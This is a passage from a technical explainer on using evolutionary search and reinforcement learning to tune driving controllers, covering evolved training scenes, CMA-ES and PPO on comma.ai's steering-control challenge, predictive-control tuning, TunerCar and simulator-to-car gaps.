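Even networks that survived unchanged had to go through the cloning step. Otherwise, the previous winner would have kept its fully trained weights while its competitors started from imperfect copies, and the search might have favoured its layout because of that head start. Cloning errors also matter less here than in a finished controller, because each network can correct them as it drives during the reinforcement learning that follows.

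Adde and colleagues ran the search with and without cloning in six set-ups. Cloning gave a higher median reward in five of them and a higher best reward in four. The best layout overall came from a search with cloning. After full training it earned a reward of 1,190, compared with 1,140 for a hand-designed layout. This 4% gain comes from one figure per layout, and training runs often vary by more than that. An oval track also tests far fewer skills than city driving.

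### Evolving the scenes a controller trains on

In the newest study, *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolve the training scenes. They argue that researchers usually choose scenes by realism, difficulty or danger, without knowing whether those scenes lead to better driving. Their method trains a controller on each candidate mixture of scenes, tests it in a simulator, and uses its driving score as the mixture's fitness.

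The scenes were 400 Waymo recordings of real traffic and about 2,200 computer-generated variations. Some variations changed the layout and movement of the traffic, and others made the scenes more dangerous. Each mixture of scenes is described by a list of numbers, including traffic density, initial speed, road curvature and the gaps between vehicles. Crossover and mutation change these numbers, and a program then picks scenes that match them.

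Each generation had ten scene mixtures, each with its own controller that trained on it for 25,000 steps. The highest-scoring controllers passed on their trained weights and scene mixtures to the next generation. The method is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on abilities they acquire during their lives. After 12 generations, a surviving line of controllers had trained for 300,000 steps, and the whole search had used 3 million.

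The score adds up results on Waymo scenes (W) and on nuScenes scenes (N), all in per cent:

score = 40 + 0.36 × success_W − 0.15 × collisions_W − 0.09 × off-road_W + 0.24 × success_N − 0.10 × collisions_N − 0.06 × off-road_N

A perfect controller scores 100. Ye and colleagues compared the best controller from the search with controllers trained in other ways, using test scenes that had played no part in training or selection:

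| Training scenes | Score | Success, Waymo | Success, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes, unchanged | 78.6 | 79.6% | 65.5% |
| From easy to hard | 79.8 | 81.0% | 66.5% |
| Deliberately dangerous | 80.1 | 81.6% | 66.5% |
| Fixed schedule based on the search | 82.7 | 85.4% | 69.2% |
| Best controller from the search | 84.0 | 82.0% | 78.3% |

The search reduced *performance loss*, the gap between a score and 100, from 21.4 with unchanged recordings to 16.0. This 25% cut in loss is a gain of 5.4 points in the score.

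That comparison favours the search in two ways. First, the best controller was the winner of a single search that used ten times as many training steps, while the score for unchanged recordings is an average of five ordinary runs. Second, about three-quarters of the gain came from nuScenes, and the search selected its winners using 50 other scenes from that dataset, so it could favour controllers that suited nuScenes.

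The fixed schedule is more convincing. Ye and colleagues averaged the mixtures that had done well in each generation into a six-stage schedule and trained five new controllers on it. These controllers used the same 300,000 steps as the other methods, cut the performance loss by 19% and scored more consistently from run to run.

The six stages of the schedule are, in order, dense traffic, smooth and well-spaced driving, fast traffic with many interactions, quiet roads with complicated edges, slow traffic with large safety margins, and calm driving. The stages do not simply get harder, and Ye and colleagues interpret the order as a rotation of skills, though they note that the generations could be divided into stages in other ways.

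They also removed parts of the method to see what mattered. With randomly chosen mixtures instead of evolved ones, the score fell from 84.0 to 71.8, which is lower than with unchanged recordings. So varied scenes are not always better than ordinary ones, although this result comes from a single run. Without inherited weights, the score was 67.9, but a large drop was to be expected because each of those controllers had only 25,000 steps of training.

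The controllers in this study learned by reinforcement learning, and the human recordings supplied only the roads and traffic. Ye and colleagues' formulation would also allow imitation learning in the training step, but they did not test it. Imitation learning would require an expert's actions in every generated scene, including scenes that no human had driven.

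## Tuning steering and acceleration outputs by evolutionary search

Evolutionary search suits problems with few parameters. The low-level controller that turns a plan into steering and pedal commands may have only three, and tuning them by hand is slow, so they are good candidates for automatic search.

### Why a good plan still needs good control

A car can stray from its planned path even when the plan is perfect. In openpilot, the driving model outputs the curvature that the car should follow. At a given speed, this curvature corresponds to a *lateral acceleration*, the car's sideways acceleration in a bend. On most cars, a separate controller then has to find the steering torque that produces this acceleration, and the right torque depends on several things that are not in the plan.

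One is the delay before a command takes effect. comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, explains in *openpilot 0.9.9* that this includes computing time, the steering motor's delay and the car's slow response. At 20 m/s, a car covers 6 m during a total delay of 0.3 seconds. The delay varies between car models and even between cars of the same model. Version 0.9.9 began estimating it during drives as a trial, and *openpilot 0.10* began using the estimates.

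The car's path also depends on its tyres and the road. A tyre's sideways force rises in proportion to its slip angle (the angle between where the wheel points and where it is going) only while that angle is small. In a hard turn, each extra degree of steering adds less force. On a road that tilts 3° to one side, gravity pulls the car sideways at about 0.5 m/s².

Cars also respond differently to the same torque. *commaSteeringControl* (2023), a dataset of about 12,500 hours of driving with openpilot engaged, covers hundreds of car models. In many of them, the power steering smooths each command before acting on it. A few behave very differently depending on the version of their steering firmware.

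openpilot deals with part of this by *feedforward*, which means calculating the torque directly from the desired lateral acceleration. A straight-line rule works fairly well for most Toyotas but badly for the Chevrolet Bolt, so comma.ai gave the Bolt a curved one. Feedback has to correct whatever error remains.

### What the three PID gains do

The standard feedback rule is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

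u = K_p × e + K_i × (sum of e × Δt) + K_d × (change in e / Δt)

Here u is the steering command, e is the target lateral acceleration minus the actual one, and Δt is the time between decisions. The three K's are the *gains*.

The proportional gain, K_p, sets how strongly the controller responds to the current error. Suppose the target lateral acceleration is zero and the car's actual lateral acceleration equals the steering command minus 0.5 m/s² because the road is tilted. With the proportional term alone, a gain of 0.25 leaves an error of 0.40 m/s², and a gain of 0.5 leaves 0.33 m/s². A higher gain reduces the error but never removes it, and if the car responds late, too high a gain makes it swing from side to side.

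The integral gain, K_i, removes the remaining error. Its term grows as long as there is an error, until the steering command cancels the effect of the road's tilt. If K_i is too large, the car overshoots, because the accumulated total takes time to shrink.

The derivative gain, K_d, multiplies the error's rate of change. This term reduces the steering when the error is already falling quickly, which damps the swings, but it also amplifies noise. If a sensor reading jumps by 0.05 m/s² in a tenth of a second, K_d multiplies a rate of change of 0.5 m/s² per second.

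The best value of each gain depends on the other two, so adjusting them one at a time works poorly. With a penalty score for each drive, a program can instead choose all three gains at once, drive a set of test routes, average the scores and try again. CMA-ES suits this search because it learns which gains should change together.

### comma.ai's controls challenge

comma.ai turned this problem into a public contest, *comma Controls Challenge v2*. Each simulated route lasts 600 steps of a tenth of a second. At every step, the controller receives the target and actual lateral acceleration, the car's speed and forward acceleration, the tilt of the road and a plan for the next five seconds. It outputs a steering command between −2 and 2.

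The simulator is a small GPT-style network that predicts the car's next lateral acceleration and uses its own predictions as inputs for later steps. The car and road states come from openpilot users' real drives, but the network learned how a car responds to steering from a simple physics simulator with realistic noise. A good score is therefore not direct evidence that a controller would steer a real car well.

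The score is a cost, so lower is better:

tracking cost = 100 × average of (actual − target)²

jerk cost = 100 × average of (change in actual lateral acceleration / Δt)²

total cost = 50 × tracking cost + jerk cost

A constant tracking error of 0.1 m/s² costs 50 points. A constant jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 0.5 m/s³ costs 25.

The two costs pull against each other. Suppose the target jumps by 1 m/s² once in a route, and the controller can produce any response it likes:

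| Response to the jump | Tracking part | Jerk part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Three equal steps, starting at the jump | 4.6 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Five equal steps, centred on the jump | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The cheapest response starts before the target changes. comma.ai's PID baseline cannot do this because it ignores the plan for the next five seconds.

### The scores

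comma.ai used CMA-ES to tune a PID controller on 20 stretches of driving, which took less than ten minutes. It then added more inputs and let CMA-ES optimise six parameters of a custom feedback rule. *RL is dumb but works* (2026) describes a different solution from April 2026, in which a neural network first copies a PID controller and then improves through PPO, the reinforcement learning method that DriveMLP also used.

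| Controller | Total cost |
|---|---|
| PID baseline | about 85 |
| Network cloned from a PID controller | about 75 |
| Six parameters tuned by CMA-ES | 48.0 |
| Cloned network after PPO | 42.2 |
| Search using the simulator's known random draws | 18.29 |

The PPO controller's score is an average over 5,000 routes. On just 100 routes it scored 40.7, so small differences between scores measured on different routes mean little.

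### What the clone needed

The first clone scored about 130, much worse than the PID baseline. Most of the improvement to 75 came from giving the network the curvature of the road as an extra input:

curvature = (lateral acceleration − road tilt effect) / speed²

The same lateral acceleration can occur in very different bends, depending on speed. On a flat road, 2 m/s² corresponds to a bend with a radius of about 35 m at 30 km/h and about 560 m at 120 km/h. Without the curvature input, the network has to learn this relationship from examples.

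The developer also changed the output from a steering command to a change in the command. PPO explores by adding random noise to actions, and adding it to the changes moves the steering more gradually than adding it to the command, which makes the steering jump at every step. Errors in the changes can build up, as described earlier for behaviour cloning, but the controller receives the resulting lateral acceleration at the next step and can correct them.

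It is unclear why the clone scored better than the baseline it resembled. It may have averaged out some of the PID controller's reactions to noise, which would have reduced the jerk cost. The network also received the future plan, although a PID controller's actions do not depend on it.

### Why PPO first made the clone worse

For months, PPO raised the cost from 75 to 100, 150 or even 300. The developer traced this to several mistakes, none of which crashed the program.

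Some of the errors were in the reward. One version left out the factor of 50 on tracking, which would favour sluggish steering. Another did not divide the change in lateral acceleration by the time step, which made the jerk penalty 100 times too small and would favour abrupt steering. A later check showed that the reward scored each command using the car's state from before the command took effect.

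The network output a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over a limited range, which keeps steering within its limits. Cloning with squared error moved the centre of the distribution to the PID controller's action but did not narrow it, so PPO started with very noisy steering, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Cloning with log-likelihood adjusted both the centre and the width.

In another version, the network also set how much noise to add in each state. It learned to output extreme actions that the noise would moderate. This appeared to work in training, but the steering was too aggressive once the noise was turned off.

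The last gain came from running each route ten times and comparing each attempt only with the others on that route, so that an easy route did not make an action look good. This lowered the cost from 43.7 to 42.2.

Running 1,000 routes at once and moving to better hardware made rollouts about 375 times faster, which helped throughout. An earlier version of the controller tested 16 candidate actions five steps ahead before choosing each command, but the final version does not need this.

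### The noise floor and the 18.29 score

The simulator responds to a steering command by drawing the next lateral acceleration at random from 1,024 possible values, weighted by probability. When the developer made it always choose the most likely value, the PPO controller's cost fell from 42 to about 10 or 11. About 30 points of the original cost therefore come from the random draws rather than from poor tracking.

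If the noise adds about the same amount to the six-parameter controller's cost, the part of the cost that better control could remove fell by a third, from about 18 points to 12, although the total fell by only 12%. This estimate is rough because controllers can react to noise differently.

The simulator sets its random seed from the name of each route's file, so a program can work out every noise draw in advance. The developer wrote a search that did this and chose steering commands to offset the upcoming noise. It scored 18.29 on 5,000 routes, but the developer did not submit it.

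The result is a list of actions for particular routes with particular noise, not a controller. With a different seed, the same actions would correct for disturbances that didn't occur. A real car's disturbances, such as gusts of wind and bumps in the road, can't be known in advance.

The developer also tried to clone these actions into a network without memory, but the network could not fit them because the right action depended on the next random draw, which was not in the network's input. The same problem arises when a teacher brakes for a pedestrian the camera cannot see. A network with memory might find some pattern in the noise, but the developer did not test one.

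### When CMA-ES beats PPO

comma.ai compared the two methods on a toy task in which a cart had to follow a moving target. CMA-ES needed about 500,000 evaluations and PPO about 1,000, so PPO seemed 500 times more efficient. The ratio depends on what counts as an evaluation. comma.ai also reports that PPO's training took 50,000 rollouts. If each CMA-ES evaluation was one rollout, the ratio is closer to ten.

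On the challenge itself, CMA-ES did better than PPO, reversing the earlier order. CMA-ES converged to good gains, while comma.ai's PPO improved during training but did not. comma.ai suspected that PPO struggled because of the noise, which can be correlated from one step to the next because the simulator feeds its noisy outputs back into itself.

PPO has to estimate which of 600 noisy actions raised or lowered the cost. CMA-ES keeps the same gains for the whole drive and uses only the average cost at the end, so it doesn't need to assign credit to individual actions. This discards information that would be useful when the noise is mild, but makes CMA-ES more robust when the noise is complicated.

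The April 2026 result shows that the noise does not rule out PPO. It also makes comma.ai's failed attempt weaker evidence against PPO, because a small fault in the reward or the output can cause the same failure. The two solutions used different controllers, so the difference in their scores may not be due to the search methods alone.

The choice between them depends mostly on the controller's size. CMA-ES can easily tune six parameters, but the PPO network has roughly 200,000 or more weights, which would make the covariance matrix that CMA-ES stores far too large.

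CMA-ES is the sensible first choice for tuning a handful of gains. It achieved most of the reduction in cost from 85 to 42, with little risk of a hidden training bug. PPO is worth the extra effort when a large network can use information that a simple rule cannot, the simulator is fast, and someone has time to check the reward carefully.

### Tuning assistance for human drivers

A genetic algorithm can also tune a PID controller to help a person steer. *Data-driven Controller for Drivers’ Steering-Wheel Operating Behaviour in Haptic Assistive Driving System* (2023) describes such a system, with a peer-reviewed version published in 2024. Five people drove in a simulator, and a small neural network learned to imitate each one. The genetic algorithm then looked for PID gains that best corrected each imitation's errors. The cost was:

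J = ∫ t × (|position error| + |heading error|) dt

The position error is multiplied by the time t to penalise errors that persist. With the tuned gains, this measure fell by 22% to 83% for the five imitated drivers.

A second component used *fuzzy logic*, a set of overlapping if-then rules, to switch smoothly between gains according to speed and error. Seven people then drove with and without the assistance. With it, the position measure fell by 56% to 77% and the heading measure by 6% to 63%.

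The improvement is hard to interpret, because everyone drove without assistance first and may have got better with practice. Speed also complicates the comparison, since the slowest unassisted driver averaged 33.3 m/s, while every assisted driver averaged at least 53.7 m/s. Over the same distance, a faster drive has less time to accumulate error, and the error measure gives later errors more weight. With a constant position error, an increase from 33.3 to 53.7 m/s would by itself cut the measure by about 60%.

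The imitated drivers also learned from unassisted driving. Once the PID controller intervenes, the car reaches different states, and a real person may react to the assistance in ways the imitation does not. Testing with people was therefore necessary, but a fair test would vary the order of the drives and report the average error per metre.

### Tuning predictive control

*Model predictive control* uses a model of the car to predict the next few steps, finds the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function, executes the first command and plans again. Unlike a PID controller, it can keep steering and acceleration within limits as it plans. The objective function's weights for position, heading, speed and changes in the commands still need tuning.

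*Autonomous driving using an optimized neural network based adaptive LPV-MPC controller* (Kebbati, Ait-Oufroukh and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to choose those weights, with 20 candidates over 15 generations. The controller steered a simulated Renault Zoe and set its speed, looking ahead ten steps, or a third of a second. A neural network estimated how the tyres would respond. The fitness function measured errors in speed, heading and position.

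The typical position error was 0.022 m, compared with 0.137 m for an earlier controller on the same course in strong simulated wind. But the earlier controller used a simpler model of the car and handled speed separately, so the genetic algorithm may account for little of the improvement. The tuning and the test also produced identical error figures, which suggests that they used the same course. The result does not show that the weights would work on another course.

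The fitness function also left out comfort. The predictive controller penalises abrupt changes in its commands, but the genetic algorithm set the size of that penalty solely to reduce tracking errors. If harsher steering tracks the path better, the search will lower the penalty.

comma.ai eventually took a different route. Its predictive controller needed careful tuning to be neither too timid nor too aggressive, and *openpilot 0.10* removed it from steering and from the experimental speed control. The driving model now learns to plan the movement back to the desired path itself.

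### TunerCar

TunerCar (O'Kelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2019, *Tech Report*) used CMA-ES to tune a one-tenth-scale racing car, searching for the racing line, the car's physical set-up and its controller settings together. For the Philadelphia track, this meant tuning 139 numbers, only three of which belonged to the path-following controller. One of the three was how far ahead the controller should aim, because the car oscillates if this distance is too short and cuts corners if it is too long.

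O'Kelly and colleagues reduced the search by calculating, rather than evolving, the fastest safe speeds for each candidate line. They still used 10,000 candidates per generation and kept the best 1%. The simulator ran about six times faster than real time and on many computers at once.

| Track | TunerCar | Best hand-tuned program |
|---|---|---|
| Torino | 17.96 s | 18.29 s |
| Porto | 8.11 s | 9.10 s |
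| Philadelphia | 16.19 s | 17.0 s |

A person driving by remote control took 22.62 seconds in Philadelphia. These comparisons favour TunerCar because most of its times came from simulation, while the others came from past races. TunerCar could also change the car's mass, balance and tyre properties. The experiment shows that CMA-ES can handle well over 100 related settings when simulation takes little compute, but not how much the three controller settings contributed.

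### Speed control and comfort

The controls challenge covers only steering, but a PID controller can also regulate speed. The error is the difference between the target and actual speed, and the output is a request for acceleration or braking. A 3° uphill slope affects speed much as a tilted road affects steering. Gravity pulls the car back at about 0.5 m/s², and the integral term builds up to compensate.

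A slow engine or brake response can make the integral term build up too far, which is called *integral wind-up*. Suppose a controller asks for 1 m/s² more acceleration, but nothing happens for half a second. With an integral gain of 1, the controller adds another 0.5 m/s² to its request. When the engine finally responds, the car accelerates too hard. comma.ai found this kind of wind-up on Toyotas, which also tended to brake harder than openpilot had asked. It reduced the discomfort by easing off the request as the car neared the requested acceleration.

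Evolutionary search can tune a speed controller using the same form of cost function as the challenge, with a weighted sum of speed error and forward jerk. The search cannot determine the weights, which depend on how much comfort the designer wants. Minimising only speed error does not penalise constant small pedal corrections, while minimising only jerk produces a controller that brakes late.

An average penalty can also hide dangerous behaviour. If very late braking adds 1,000 penalty points to one drive in 1,000, the average rises by only one point, and a slightly smoother ride on the other drives can cancel that increase. The search should therefore reject any candidate that falls below a minimum following distance, however low its average penalty.

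### When simulated gains fail on a real car

A small difference in delay can turn a good gain into a dangerous one. Take a controller with only the integral term, making ten decisions a second, and a car whose lateral acceleration exactly follows the steering command after a delay:

| Delay | Higher gain: change in error per step | Lower gain: change in error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | −80% | −30% |
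| 0.2 s | −11% | −45% |
| 0.3 s | +8% | −19% |

The higher gain adds 0.8 times the current error to the command at every step, and the lower gain adds 0.3 times. In a simulator with a delay of 0.1 seconds, any sensible search selects the higher gain. On a car with a delay of 0.3 seconds, that gain causes side-to-side swings that double in size about every second. Testing every candidate at all three delays would rule it out.

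Learned simulators can hide the same fault. An earlier comma.ai model of steering did not reproduce fast oscillations correctly because the recordings contained few examples of them. Drivers usually switched openpilot off when these oscillations occurred. A search using that simulator could choose gains that cause oscillation without being penalised for it.

comma.ai now adds disturbances when training its neural-network controllers. *openpilot 0.11* lists errors in the delay, steering, road slope, accelerator and brake, and calls such noise essential for coping with the real world. It also reports that networks trained in hand-written simulators learned to exploit the simulators' faults. A PID controller is less able to exploit such faults because it has only three gains, but a search can still set those gains too high.

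Measuring the real car also helps. O'Kelly and colleagues weighed their racing car, dragged it sideways to measure its grip, and found in 19 speed tests that it drove about 0.5 m/s slower than commanded. An engineer tuning a full-size car can likewise measure its delay and response first, search over a range around those values, and begin road tests at low speed with a limit on the steering command.
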